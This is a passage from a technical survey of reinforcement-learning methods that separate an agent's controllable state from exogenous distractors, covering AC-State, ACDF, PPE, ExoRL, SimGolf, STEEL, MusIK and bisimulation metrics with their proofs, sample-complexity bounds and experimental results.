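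They therefore define the witness distance between two states, $W(u, v)$, as the smallest $k$ for which there is a state, called the witness, from which the agent can reach either $u$ or $v$ in exactly $k$ steps. The witness may be $u$ or $v$ itself. In the corridor, cell 2 is a witness for cells 0 and 4, since two moves left reach cell 0 and two moves right reach cell 4. No pair of cells has a witness distance above 2, which is why two-step prediction was enough to separate all five cells, even though the diameter is 4.

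The witness distance can also exceed the diameter. Levine and colleagues show this with four states, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, where the agent's choice matters only in $a$. A system with the properties they describe has two loops through $a$. One action leads around $a \to b \to c \to a$, and the other leads around $a \to d \to a$. The longest shortest route, such as the one from $d$ to $c$, takes three steps, so $D = 3$. Starting from $a$, the agent can be in these states:

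| Steps after $a$ | If it first went to $b$ | If it first went to $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $b$ | $d$ |
| 2 | $c$ | $a$ |
| 3 | $a$ | $b$ or $d$ |
| 4 | $b$ or $d$ | $a$ or $c$ |

With a horizon of 3, the classifier uses only the first three rows. In those rows, state $c$ appears only after two steps, and $d$ appears only after one or three. The classifier also receives the number of steps, $k$, so it can tell $c$ from $d$ even if they share a code. The smallest encoder with the lowest loss therefore has three codes instead of four, and it can merge $c$ with either $d$ or $b$. Only the fourth row separates $c$ from $d$, because an agent now in $d$ first went to $b$, while an agent now in $c$ first went to $d$. The witness distance between $c$ and $d$ is therefore 4.

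The merger matters because the agent can choose whether to be in $c$ or $d$ four steps after leaving $a$. An agent that plans with the merged code cannot make that choice, and it may stop in $d$ when its goal is $c$.

### When no horizon is long enough

In some systems, even an unlimited horizon isn't enough. Levine and colleagues' example is like a small railway. From a junction, the agent can send a train around a left loop with stations L1 and L2 or a right loop with stations R1 and R2. Both loops return the train to the junction after three steps, and actions have no effect anywhere else.

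The train is at L1 or R1 one step after the junction, and at L2 or R2 two steps after. After three steps it is back at the junction, where the agent chooses again, so later positions contain no information about the first choice. The classifier therefore doesn't have to distinguish L1 from L2, or R1 from R2, at any gap, and AC-State learns only three codes: "junction", "left loop" and "right loop". From the code "left loop", the agent can't predict whether the train will stay in the loop or return to the junction.

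The railway is periodic, meaning the train can return to a station only after a multiple of three steps. From any starting point, the train cannot reach L1 and L2 in the same number of steps, so their witness distance is infinite. Levine and colleagues prove that, in a system with a finite diameter, two states have an infinite witness distance only when the controllable dynamics are periodic and the states belong to different phases of the cycle.

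All other pairs have a witness distance of at most $2D^2 + D$. The proof uses the fact that, in an aperiodic system, every state lies on loops whose lengths have no common factor. These loops can be chosen so that the shortest has at most $D + 1$ steps and the longest at most $2D + 1$. By a theorem of Issai Schur, the agent can combine them to return to the state after exactly $n$ steps, for any $n \ge D \times 2D = 2D^2$. From there, it can reach any other state in at most $D$ more steps. By adjusting how long it loops, it can arrive at either of two states after the same total number of steps.

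For $D = 3$ the bound is 21, while the actual witness distance in the four-state system is 4. But no general bound can be much smaller, since Levine and colleagues construct arbitrarily large systems in which AC-State fails at every horizon up to roughly $D^2/2$.

### ACDF: a longer horizon and a forward model

Their repair is called ACDF, short for "AC-State + D′ + Forward". It chooses the smallest encoder that minimises

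$$\mathbb{E}_{k \le D'}\left[-\log P(a_t \mid f(x_t), f(x_{t+k}); k)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[-\log g(f(x_{t+1}) \mid f(x_t), a_t)\right].$$

The first term is the AC-State loss with a longer horizon $D'$, which must be at least the largest finite witness distance. If only the diameter is known, $2D^2 + D$ is always enough. The second term trains a forward model $g$ to predict the next code from the current code and the action. Its loss is zero only if the codes evolve deterministically.

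The forward term resolves the railway example because an encoder with a single "left loop" code can't predict when the train will return to the junction, so its forward loss is above zero. In the four-state system, the forward term rules out merging $b$ with $c$, because $b$ leads to $c$ and $c$ leads to $a$. But it doesn't rule out merging $c$ with $d$, since both lead to $a$ whatever the agent does. Only the longer horizon separates them. The forward term can't replace action prediction, because an encoder that gives every image the same code predicts the next code perfectly.

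Two states in different phases of a cycle might still behave identically, in which case the forward term doesn't separate them. This is harmless because the states then differ only in phase, which advances at every step whatever the agent does and so belongs in the exogenous state.

Levine and colleagues prove that every encoder that minimises the ACDF loss is valid, and that the smallest of them is a minimal-state encoder. Like the AC-State theorem, this result assumes unlimited data and a perfect minimum of the loss, which training a neural network may not reach.

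They call the cases where AC-State fails "edge cases", because a single state in which the agent can stay put is enough to remove the problem. Suppose the agent can wait in state $c$, and it needs four steps to reach $u$ but only three to reach $v$. If it waits one step before leaving for $v$, both trips take four steps. The witness distance is therefore never more than $D$. The corridor's agent can wait by pushing against a wall, and Lamb and colleagues' robot arm also stayed in place when a wall blocked it. This may be why the gap in the proof had no visible effect in that experiment. From 14,000 random moves, AC-State learned codes that identified the arm's true position with 99.8% accuracy, compared with 86.8% for a one-step inverse model.

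Levine and colleagues found that a simpler repair, adding waiting steps to the data by duplicating some images, fails because it also pauses the television. An encoder that keeps the television frame can then detect the artificial pauses and predict actions better than the correct encoder, so training would favour keeping the frame. They also considered predicting every action on the path instead of only the first, which works for the railway but merges two states in a six-state system they construct.

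### How AC-State and ACDF compare in experiments

Levine and colleagues first compared the two methods on systems with only ten possible observations. The systems were small enough for a computer to try every possible encoder, so limited data was the only source of error. They ran 50 simulations of each setting with random actions.

One system had five controllable states in two loops of three and five steps, with a diameter of 4. AC-State failed at every horizon up to 6. At a horizon of 7, it found a smallest correct encoder in 72% of simulations with 200 steps of data and in 96% with 3,200. ACDF succeeded in every simulation at every horizon tested, including 1. ACDF also needed less data in another system, where AC-State's original horizon was long enough. With 200 steps and a horizon of 3, ACDF succeeded in all simulations there and AC-State in 58%.

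Another system, with ten states and a diameter of 9, was designed to be difficult for ACDF as well. With 16,000 steps of data, ACDF needed a horizon of 13 to succeed in 96% of simulations, while AC-State needed 22 to reach 98%. The general bound for this system is $2 \times 81 + 9 = 171$, but using it would probably be a mistake. A horizon longer than necessary does no harm with unlimited data, but it can lower the success rate when data is limited. With 4,000 steps, ACDF succeeded in 96% of simulations at a horizon of 16 but only 28% at 30.

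The neural-network experiments used images of nine mazes, with the agent moving in one and random agents moving in the others. Each maze had four rooms in the ordinary version and was a track of 40 positions in the periodic version, where the agent could return to a position only after a multiple of ten steps. Each method learned from 5,000 random steps and then planned routes with its learned table of transitions. A training run counted as a success if at least 98% of 1,000 planned routes ended in the right place.

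| | Ordinary maze | Periodic track |
|---|---|---|
| AC-State | 20 of 20 runs | 1 of 20 runs |
| ACDF | 20 of 20 runs | 19 of 20 runs |

ACDF's one failure was close, with 97.5% of routes correct. The result supports the forward term but not the advice about horizons. According to the theory, the horizon should be at least 10, the largest finite witness distance on the periodic track. But ACDF succeeded only with a horizon of 1, and every run with a horizon of 5 or 10 failed. The theory is about which encoder has the lowest loss, and the networks may have been unable to find that encoder at longer horizons. The forward term also makes training harder, because the codes it has to predict keep changing as the encoder learns. Levine and colleagues reduced this problem by letting the forward loss update the encoder only at every fifth training step.

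### If the controllable dynamics are random

Suppose the corridor floor is slippery, so each move goes the wrong way 10% of the time. From cell 1, either action can now lead to cell 0 or cell 2. The induction no longer works, because it relies on some actions being impossible given where the agent ended up.

The Bayes argument doesn't need determinism, so the television still cancels out. If the agent moves from cell 1 to cell 0, "left" has a probability of 0.9, and if it moves to cell 2, "left" has a probability of 0.1. An encoder that merges cells 0 and 2 therefore still has a higher action-prediction loss. But the theorem doesn't guarantee this for every random system. Lamb and colleagues note that people can use AC-State without determinism, though part of the proof then fails. ACDF depends on determinism more directly, because without it even the correct encoder can't reach zero forward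 loss.

Other algorithms have guarantees for random dynamics, but they rely on assumptions that a robot in a real corridor doesn't meet. According to Levine and colleagues' work on learning from a single trajectory, ExoRL (2022) assumes that the observation is already a list of separate variables, so it only has to find which ones matter. A 2024 algorithm by Mhammedi and colleagues works with general observations but needs a simulator that can return to any observation the agent has already seen.

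### If the state is continuous

A joint angle or a velocity can take infinitely many values, so looking for the encoder with the fewest codes is no longer useful, and the table of transitions would need infinitely many rows. Levine and colleagues credit Mhammedi and colleagues (2020) with proving a guarantee for the special case where controllable states follow linear dynamics, even when the agent sees them only through complex observations.

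Outside that case, multi-step inverse models are mostly an empirical technique. PcLast (Koul et al., 2023) uses one to learn continuous states for planning. It also has a forward model, but that model's loss doesn't train the encoder, so it can't correct the encoder as ACDF's forward term does.

Recent world models also apply inverse losses to continuous states. *Sensorimotor World Models* tests its one-step inverse loss on tasks that include pushing an object and moving a cube with a robot arm. *CF-JEPA* uses an inverse loss to separate the two parts of its latent state, and reports better robustness than with an ordinary inverse loss. These results suggest that action prediction is useful for continuous states, but they don't show that it recovers the whole controllable state and nothing else.

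### If the agent can't go back, or its data have gaps

Assuming a finite diameter rules out irreversible events. If a door locks behind the agent in the corridor, the agent can never collect more data about the cells on the other side. Lamb and colleagues give the example of a robot that gets permanently stuck or damaged. An algorithm that can restart the agent, such as the one by Efroni and colleagues, doesn't need a way back, but someone may have to carry the robot to its starting position.

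Even when every state is reachable, random actions may take too long to visit them all. In Lamb and colleagues' maze with reset actions, a random agent visited no more than 25% of the 68 states in 25,000 steps, while the version of AC-State that plans its exploration visited all of them.

In a periodic system, a single run can also miss some combinations of states, however long it lasts. Suppose the television repeats three frames in step with the railway. One long run then shows each station with only one of the frames, which covers five of the 15 combinations. If the agent might later start in one of the other combinations, it needs training data from a separate run. The ACDF proof therefore allows for several runs, and the experiment on the periodic track used 25.

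### If the agent reacts to distractors

The theorem also fails if the policy depends even slightly on the television. Suppose the screen is bright or dark at random, and the agent goes right with probability 0.6 when it is bright and 0.4 when it is dark. On a two-step trip from cell 2 back to cell 2, only the brightness of the first image helps predict the first action. An encoder that records brightness therefore predicts actions slightly better than one that doesn't. AC-State's two-stage objective keeps only the encoders with the lowest loss, so it rejects the correct five-code encoder.

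The practical version may work in more cases because it adds a bottleneck penalty to the loss. Knowing the brightness lowers the prediction loss by only about 0.03 bits on such a trip, while storing it takes up to one bit. A strong enough penalty would remove the brightness from the state, but neither theorem guarantees this. Bastankhah and colleagues later tested AC-State on data that depend on the noise.

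### If one image doesn't show the whole state

A single photograph of a moving car doesn't show its speed, so the agent needs several images to work out the state. *Generalizing Multi-Step Inverse Models for Representation Learning to Finite-Memory POMDPs* (Wu, Evans and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a fixed number of recent observations and actions is enough to identify the current controllable state, and that a fixed number of later ones is enough to identify it in hindsight.

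These assumptions are weaker than requiring every image to show the state, but they can still fail. Suppose a pillar hides cells 1 and 2. An agent that entered from cell 0 can tell which one it is in by remembering its moves. But if it can go back and forth behind the pillar for any length of time, no fixed number of past steps is always enough to identify its cell.

Wu and colleagues show that giving the encoder the entire history defeats the purpose of multi-step prediction. The history up to time $t + k$ includes the images immediately before and after action $a_t$. A network can infer the action from those two images and store it, which reduces the task to one-step prediction and allows the same mergers, such as that of cells 0 and 3. If the history also includes the agent's actions, the network can copy $a_t$ without learning any state.

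MIK+A (masked inverse kinematics with actions) hides the steps between times $t$ and $t + k$. One encoder reads a short window of observations and actions ending at $t$, and another reads a window starting at $t + k$. The best possible prediction then depends only on the controllable states at those two times. The second encoder is needed only during training, so the agent can act without seeing the future.

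They tested this in navigation tasks where the agent controls its acceleration and, in some versions, curtains block part of the view. With added exogenous noise, the errors in estimating the true state were:

| What the model reads | No curtain | Three curtains |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 47.6% | 52.7% |
| Entire history | 9.9% | 13.2% |
| Entire history, with actions | 18.8% | 18.9% |
| Past and future windows | 10.1% | 14.7% |
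| Past and future windows, with actions (MIK+A) | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| Two past windows, with actions | 5.8% | 7.2% |

Adding actions nearly doubled the entire-history model's error in the version without curtains, but reduced the error for MIK+A. The method in the last row reads one window ending at time $t$ and another ending at $t + k$. When $k$ is small, the later window contains the action the model is supposed to predict, and Wu and colleagues construct a system where this makes the method fail. It did slightly better than MIK+A in these tasks, though, so the flaw may matter little in practice. The tasks also violated one of MIK+A's assumptions, because the agent loses all its speed when it hits a wall, and its earlier speed can't be determined from later observations.

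The guarantee for MIK+A relies on the original AC-State theorem with gaps of up to $D$, so its proof is incomplete in the same way. The guarantee also needs the longer horizon, and a forward term if the dynamics are periodic. Levine and colleagues expect MIK+A to be straightforward to combine with ACDF.

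## How much data do the methods with proofs need?

The guarantees for AC-State and ACDF assume unlimited data, so they don't show how many steps a robot needs. A finite-sample guarantee puts an upper limit on the sample complexity.

The most important property of this limit is which features of the problem make it grow. The aim is a limit that grows with the number of cells in the corridor (five) but not with the number of television frames (1,000), because the frames don't affect where a move leads.

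The images still affect the bound through the set of candidates from which an algorithm chooses its encoder or classifier. This set could be all possible settings of a neural network, for example, and the bound contains the logarithm of the number of candidates. Suppose a wrong candidate makes mistakes on at least 10% of images. The chance that it gets $m$ random images right is at most $0.9^m$. With a million candidates, 160 images are enough to rule out every wrong one with 95% probability, and with a trillion candidates, 291 are enough. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that an agent with ordinary access to its environment can't avoid this logarithm in the worst case. A more complicated scene may need a richer set of candidates, so "independent of the exogenous state" means only that the size of that state doesn't enter the bound directly.

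### Predictive Path Elimination

The algorithm of Efroni and colleagues is called Predictive Path Elimination (PPE). A path is a sequence of actions that the agent fixes before an episode starts and then carries out without looking. PPE works forward through the episode and keeps one path for each controllable state that the agent can reach at each time step:

1. Extend every path kept so far by each possible action.
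2. Pick one of the extended paths at random, follow it from the start, and store the final image. Repeat this many times.
3. Train a classifier to predict from an image which path produced it.
4. For each pair of paths, compare the probabilities that the classifier gives them, and average the difference over all the images. If the average is close to zero, drop one of the two paths.
5. Move on to the next time step.

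Suppose every episode in the corridor starts in cell 2. The paths "left" and "right" end in cells 1 and 3, and PPE keeps both. Extending each by one step gives four paths. Left-left ends in cell 0, right-right ends in cell 4, and left-right and right-left both end in cell 2. For an image of cell 2, the best classifier gives left-right and right-left a probability of 1/2 each, whatever is on television. The average difference between their probabilities is zero, so PPE drops one of the two paths.

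The average difference between left-left and left-right is 1/2, because a quarter of the images show cell 0, where their probabilities are 1 and 0, and half show cell 2, where they are 0 and 1/2. This is above PPE's cut-off of 5/8 divided by the number of paths, or about 0.16 here, so PPE keeps both paths. It never has to compare more than ten paths at a time (five cells times two actions), although there are over a million possible sequences of 20 actions.

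As in the Bayes argument, the television cancels out because a path fixed in advance can't depend on it. Over-abstraction doesn't occur either, because with deterministic moves a given path always ends in the same cell. At the end, the classifier also serves as an encoder, and the record of which paths merged gives the table of transitions.

With probability at least $1 - \delta$, PPE finds paths to all the controllable states in a number of episodes of order

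$$(SA)^2\, H \log\frac{|\mathcal{F}|}{\delta},$$

leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic terms. $S$ is the number of controllable states, $A$ is the number of actions, $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of candidate classifiers, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure.

The square comes from step 4. There are up to $SA$ paths, so the difference PPE has to detect can be as small as about $1/(SA)$, and measuring a quantity to that precision takes about $(SA)^2$ samples. PPE does this once for each of the $H$ time steps.

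In the corridor, $(SA)^2$ is $(5 \times 2)^2 = 100$. If every television frame made a new state, the value would be $(5{,}000 \times 2)^2 = 10^8$, a million times larger. This illustrates how the formula scales and is not a measured result. The absolute numbers are also far too large to be practical. With a million candidates, 20-step episodes and $\delta = 0.05$, PPE's own setting is about 35,000 episodes per time step once the agent can reach all five cells. A corridor this simple would surely need far fewer, but the proof must cover the worst case.

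The guarantee also requires that the set of candidates contain the ideal classifier, and that the controllable dynamics, including the starting state, be almost deterministic. In the corridor with 20-step episodes, the guarantee holds only if a move goes wrong at most about once in 800 tries. The slippery floor, where one move in ten goes wrong, is far outside this limit.

### Why earlier guarantees grow with the television

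HOMER, an algorithm from 2020, has a finite-sample guarantee for block MDPs, but it under-abstracts when the television plays a programme. It trains a classifier to tell real transitions from imposters, in which the second image comes from elsewhere in the data. Suppose the agent goes right from cell 2 while the television shows frame 17. The real next image shows cell 3 and frame 18, while an imposter might show cell 3 and frame 400. Only the frame distinguishes the two, so training favours an encoder that keeps it.

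Efroni and colleagues prove this for the simple case where the exogenous state stays fixed throughout an episode. An image with frame 17 can then only follow another image with frame 17. HOMER's criterion therefore separates all 5,000 combinations of cell and frame, and the amount of data HOMER needs grows with the number of combinations.

A broader family of guarantees depends on the Bellman rank, which is the rank of a table with one row for each policy and one column for each candidate value function (a function that predicts future reward). Each entry is the candidate's average error on the states that the policy visits. The rank is the smallest number of rows from which all the others can be built as weighted sums. If the rank is low, a few policies are enough to expose all the wrong candidates.

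Efroni and colleagues construct a problem with two controllable states in which the Bellman rank equals the number of exogenous states. In a corridor version, the television would show one of 1,000 frames for a whole episode. Policy 17 always reaches the goal unless the screen shows frame 17, when it makes a mistake on the last move. Value function 17 is correct except that it predicts a reward after that mistake. Only policy 17 makes the mistake, so only running policy 17 reveals the error. Each of the other frames has a matching policy and value function. A table of errors with a row for each policy and a column for each value function therefore has nonzero entries only on its diagonal, and its rank is 1,000. An algorithm that relies on Bellman rank may have to rule out the candidate value functions one by one, even though the best policy ignores the television.

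### PPE on a combination lock

Efroni and colleagues tested PPE on a problem designed to make exploration hard. At each step the agent has ten actions, and one wrong choice puts it in a bad state for the rest of the episode. One sequence of correct actions earns a reward of 1, and a decoy sequence earns 0.1. With 40 steps, a random sequence has roughly a one in $10^{40}$ chance of earning the full reward. The distractor has as many bits as the episode has steps, and each bit flips with probability 0.1 at every step. With 40 bits, there are about a trillion exogenous states.

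Each algorithm had up to 500,000 episodes to get within 0.5 of the best possible reward. Based on the median of five runs, the results were:

| Algorithm | Lock lengths solved (of 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps) |
|---|---|
| PPE | 5, 10, 20 and 40 |
| PPO, a standard policy-learning method | none |
| PPO with a bonus for exploring | 5 and 10 |
| HOMER | none |
| HOMER with a one-step inverse model instead | none |
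| Bisimulation, which groups states by reward and transitions | none |

A separate test on a very short lock helps explain two of the failures. HOMER's encoder was accurate without the distractor but much less accurate with it. The one-step inverse model was less sensitive to the distractor, but it had trouble separating the two good states even when the distractor was absent.

PPE also recovered the transitions of a 7 × 7 grid world from images overlaid with five drifting ellipses. It made no wrong mergers after 200,000 episodes per time step. After 500,000, in roughly 200,000 comparisons, it still failed to merge 56 pairs of paths that led to the same state. Missed mergers only waste effort, whereas a single wrong merger can hide a state from the agent. But 200,000 episodes per time step is a lot for a grid with fewer than 200 controllable states, so the experiment is better evidence for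 the theory than for PPE as a practical method.

### If moves have random effects

*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (Efroni, Foster and colleagues, 2022) handles random dynamics by assuming simpler observations. In its exogenous MDP (ExoMDP), the agent sees $d$ variables, each with $n$ possible values. At most $k$ of them are controllable, but the agent doesn't know which. There are then up to $S = n^k$ controllable states. A corridor robot might have 1,000 sensors, one that reads its cell and 999 that read parts of the television screen.

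Testing whether actions affect each variable isn't enough. An action may affect a variable only in a state the agent must plan to reach, and the agent can't plan well before it knows which variables matter. Also, if the agent's policy depends on an exogenous variable, its movements become correlated with that variable.

Their solution is a procedure called OSSR (Optimization-Selection State Refinement). It looks for the smallest set of variables that lets the agent reach every target as reliably as it could by reading any other allowed set. Knowing the television frame never helps the agent reach cell 4, so the smallest set leaves out the television. With limited data the estimates are noisy, so OSSR adds a penalty for each extra variable. The full algorithm, ExoRL, uses OSSR to find policies that reach the controllable states, then uses those policies to learn a task. It needs a number of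 episodes of order

$$A S^3 H^2 (S + H^2)\, k^3 \log\frac{d n A H}{\delta} \left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{1}{\rho^2}\right).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is how far the policy's expected reward may fall short of the best possible. The reachability limit $\rho$ means that for every controllable state the agent can reach, some policy reaches it with probability at least $\rho$.

The number of variables $d$ appears only inside a logarithm, so doubling the robot's sensors to 2,000 barely changes the bound. A table over all 1,000 sensors would have $5^{1000}$ states if each sensor had five values. Computing time grows much faster with $d$ than the data requirement does, because ExoRL checks every set of up to $k$ variables, which is about 167 million sets for 1,000 variables and $k = 3$. Camera images expose a more serious limit: ExoRL can't replace an encoder, because no fixed set of pixels corresponds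 to the agent's position.

*The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) returns to images and still allows random dynamics, but its algorithm, SimGolf, needs to reset the agent to any observation it has already seen. SimGolf tests whether a candidate value function's prediction equals the average of the next reward plus the function's own next prediction. With random dynamics, one outcome gives only a noisy estimate of this average. Squaring the difference between the prediction and the estimate adds the variance of the noise to the error, so a correct candidate can look worse than a wrong one. Resets let the agent repeat the same action from the same observation and average out the noise.

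SimGolf's bound depends on coverability instead of the Bellman rank. Suppose a dataset contains all cells and actions equally often, and each frame as often as the television shows it. No policy can make the television show a frame more often, so any policy visits each combination of cell, frame and action at most $SA = 10$ times as often as it appears in this dataset, however many frames there are. Mhammedi and colleagues say coverability is essentially the only useful structural property known to hold for Ex-BMDPs.

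The resulting bound is of order $H^5 S^3 A^3 \log|\Phi| / \varepsilon^4$, where $|\Phi|$ is the number of candidate encoders. SimGolf has no efficient implementation, because it has to search all candidate value functions at once. The same paper offers a more efficient algorithm, RVFS, but its guarantee covers only exogenous noise that is weakly correlated over time. Both algorithms need resets that restore the television's frame as well as the agent's position, which is possible in a game emulator but not for a robot in a real corridor.

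### Learning from one run without resets

STEEL, the three-phase algorithm in the single-trajectory paper by Levine and colleagues, needs no resets. When the controllable dynamics are deterministic, an agent that keeps repeating the same sequence of actions eventually enters a loop. STEEL uses the repeated visits to the same states in place of resets.

**Learning the transitions.** In the corridor, STEEL might start by repeating "right" until the agent is stuck against the wall in cell 4. Repeating "left" then takes it to cell 0. STEEL records only the final loop each time, so it hasn't yet recorded the cells in between. Next, it finds a sequence of actions that reaches an unknown transition from either known cell. "Left, right" works, since "left" is still unknown in cell 4 and "right" is unknown in cell 0. Repeating it from cell 0 moves the agent back and forth between cells 0 and 1, which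 adds a new cell and two transitions. Each round adds at least one transition, so learning the corridor's ten transitions takes at most ten rounds.

**Collecting more images.** STEEL can now get from any state to any other, so it keeps revisiting the states and storing more images of each.

**Training the encoder.** For each state, STEEL trains a classifier to distinguish images of that state from images of all other states. The encoder assigns a new image to the state whose classifier has the highest output.

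During the first phase, STEEL tests whether two batches of images show the same cell by trying to train a classifier that separates them perfectly. If both batches show cell 1 and their television frames are drawn at random from the programme, no classifier is likely to succeed. But if the television shows a news bulletin in one batch and a football match in the other, a classifier could use that difference to separate them, and STEEL would split cell 1 in two. To avoid this, STEEL uses images that are spaced out in time.

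The necessary gap depends on the mixing time of the exogenous state, which is the number of steps after which the current frame depends little on the first one. By that point, the distribution of frames must be within a total variation distance of 1/4 of its long-run distribution, whatever the first frame was. STEEL must be given an upper bound on this time, $\hat{t}$, in advance. The need for a finite mixing time rules out a television that plays 1,000 frames in a fixed loop, because the first frame determines all the later ones.

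If $N$ is a known upper limit on the number of controllable states, $D$ is the diameter, $\varepsilon$ is the encoder's allowed error rate on each state and $L$ is $\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)$, STEEL needs a number of steps of order

$$\left(N D S^2 A + S A\, \hat{t} + \frac{S^2 D}{\varepsilon} + \frac{S\, \hat{t}}{\varepsilon}\right) L,$$

leaving out smaller logarithmic terms. For the corridor with $N = 5$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\hat{t} = 100$, the four terms in brackets are 1,000, 1,000, 2,000 and 10,000. Most of the cost comes from waiting for the television to change. The number of frames doesn't appear in the formula, but it can affect the mixing time. If the television drifted randomly forwards and backwards through its 1,000 frames, mixing would take tens of thousands of steps.

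Levine and colleagues tested STEEL on combination locks with 20, 30 and 40 controllable states, and on the nine-maze images from the earlier experiments with AC-State and ACDF. It recovered the correct encoder and transitions in all 20 runs of each setting. With the environment's other settings fixed, every run took the same number of steps, regardless of the distractors. The longest lock took 7.9 million steps and the mazes took 41 million.

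AC-State and ACDF need only about 1,000 to 10,000 steps in the same mazes. STEEL therefore used thousands of times as much data, even though its candidate classifiers were very simple (each used a single component of the observation). STEEL needs the extra steps for its proof to cover the worst case, and to explore reliably in problems like the 40-state lock, where random actions have only about a one in $10^{12}$ chance of getting from the first state to the last.

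### Does MusIK's guarantee cover exogenous noise?

Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2023) combined multi-step action prediction with systematic exploration in the MusIK algorithm, presented in *Representation Learning with Multi-Step Inverse Kinematics*. To learn how to reach states at a later time step, the agent takes a random action and then follows one of several policies it has already built. A model takes the images from before the action and from the later time step, and predicts both the action and the policy. The agent uses these predictions to find which action and policy together are most likely to lead to each latent state.

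MusIK handles random dynamics and doesn't need a reachability limit like ExoRL's $\rho$. But its guarantee is for block MDPs, so the frames of a television programme count as part of the latent state. Write $Z$ for the number of joint states. The bound is then of order

$$\frac{A^2 Z^{10} H^4 \left(A Z^3 + \log(|\Phi| H^2/\delta)\right)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With independent frames, $Z$ is 5 and $Z^{10}$ is about 10 million. With a programme, $Z$ is 5,000 and $Z^{10}$ is about $10^{37}$, so the guarantee still holds but is too loose to be useful. Mhammedi and colleagues say the dependence on the number of states is loose, so the true requirement may be much smaller. MusIK's action-prediction objective resembles AC-State's, so MusIK might ignore some exogenous noise in practice, but its theorem doesn't cover this.

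The experiment didn't test it either. It used combination locks without an exogenous state, and MusIK found the best policy for a 100-step lock with just over a third as many episodes as HOMER and BRIEE, another method with proofs.

### How the guarantees compare

*Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2025) presents the newest result for Ex-BMDPs themselves. Its method, CRAFT, learns from videos of two agents that behave differently, without any record of their actions. Such learning is impossible in general from a single set of videos. The bound on the data CRAFT needs grows as $1/\alpha^4$, where $\alpha$ measures how much the two agents' choices differ in every state, so halving $\alpha$ can require 16 times as much data.

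Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026) prove in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* that when exogenous variables may matter to the agent, the reward it loses while learning must depend on the number of exogenous states. In *Minimax PAC Bounds for Learning in Exogenous Contextual MDPs*, Pla, Richard and colleagues (2026) bound the number of samples needed when exogenous contexts affect rewards and transitions but are independent from step to step.

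In the table, $L$ is the logarithm of the number of candidate functions divided by $\delta$, and the bounds leave out constants and smaller logarithmic terms. The meaning of $\varepsilon$ varies by method. It is the allowed loss of reward for ExoRL and SimGolf, and the encoder's error rate for STEEL. For MusIK, it is a probability threshold, and the method may ignore states that no policy reaches with at least that probability.

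| Method | Main assumptions | Resets | Controllable dynamics | Order of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-State, ACDF | Finite diameter, data from an endogenous policy | Not needed | Deterministic | None, since the proofs assume unlimited data |
| PPE | Candidates include the ideal classifier | To nearly the same controllable state | Nearly deterministic | $(SA)^2 H L$ episodes |
| ExoRL | Observation is a list of $d$ variables, at most $k$ of them controllable | To a random start | Random | $A S^3 H^2 (S + H^2) k^3 \log(dnAH/\delta)\,(1/\varepsilon^2 + 1/\rho^2)$ episodes |
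| SimGolf | Reward depends only on the controllable state | To any observation already seen | Random | $H^5 S^3 A^3 L/\varepsilon^4$ samples |
| STEEL | Known limits on the number of states, diameter and mixing time | Not needed | Deterministic | $(N D S^2 A + S A \hat{t} + S^2 D/\varepsilon + S \hat{t}/\varepsilon)\, L$ steps |
| MusIK | Block MDP, so a time-correlated distractor counts towards $Z$ | To a random start | Random | $A^2 Z^{10} H^4 (A Z^3 + L)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes |
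| CRAFT | Videos of two different agents that both ignore the distractors | Every video starts in the same controllable state | Deterministic | $H^2 (N^2 + L)/\alpha^4$ examples of each transition, times factors for coverage and accuracy |

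## What other signals can pick out the controllable state?

Most methods so far learn by predicting the agent's recorded actions, and their guarantees hold only if those actions don't depend on the television. Researchers have also tried to find the controllable state from rewards, the range of outcomes an agent can bring about, and the difference between acting and waiting. These signals don't all pick out the same state. Video with no record of actions is the hardest case, because it may not show which moving thing is the agent.

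### Rewards and bisimulation

A bisimulation groups states that are interchangeable for earning reward. States $s_i$ and $s_j$ can share a group only if, for every action $a$ and every group $G$,

$$R(s_i, a) = R(s_j, a) \quad \text{and} \quad P(G \mid s_i, a) = P(G \mid s_j, a).$$

Here $R$ is the immediate reward and $P(G \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the next state belongs to $G$. Suppose only cell 4 gives a reward. Cell 3 then differs from cell 2, because moving right from cell 3 reaches the reward. Cell 2 differs from cell 1, because moving right from cell 2 reaches cell 3, and so on down the corridor. Two images of cell 3 with different television frames can share a group, because the frame affects neither the reward nor the agent's next cell.

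Estimated rewards and probabilities are almost never exactly equal, so practical methods use a bisimulation metric, which measures how different two states are:

$$d(s_i, s_j) = \max_a \left[(1-c)\,|R(s_i,a) - R(s_j,a)| + c\, W_1\big(P(\cdot \mid s_i,a),\, P(\cdot \mid s_j,a)\big)\right].$$

The number $c$, which is below 1, sets how much the future counts. $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance, measured by $d$, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. When moves are deterministic, $W_1$ is the distance between the two next cells. If $c = 1/2$ and cell 4 gives a reward of 1, the distances between neighboring cells shrink farther from the reward: 2/3 between cells 3 and 4, 1/3 between cells 2 and 3, and 1/6 and 1/12 for the next two pairs.

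If every state gives the same reward, all the distances are zero. The reward term vanishes, so no two states can be further apart than $c$ times the largest distance, $D$. This includes the two states furthest apart, so $D \le cD$, which is possible only if $D = 0$. The metric therefore merges all five cells.

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, turned the metric into a training loss for images. Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), takes two stored observations with codes $z_i$ and $z_j$ and rewards $r_i$ and $r_j$, and minimises

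$$\left(\|z_i - z_j\|_1 - |r_i - r_j| - \gamma\, W_2(\hat{P}_i, \hat{P}_j)\right)^2.$$

$\hat{P}_i$ and $\hat{P}_j$ are a forward model's predictions of the next codes, $\gamma$ is the weight on the future, and $W_2$ is a version of the Wasserstein distance that is easy to compute for bell-shaped distributions. The loss pushes the distance between two codes towards the bisimulation distance. An agent that has not found any reward can bring this loss to zero by giving every image the same code.

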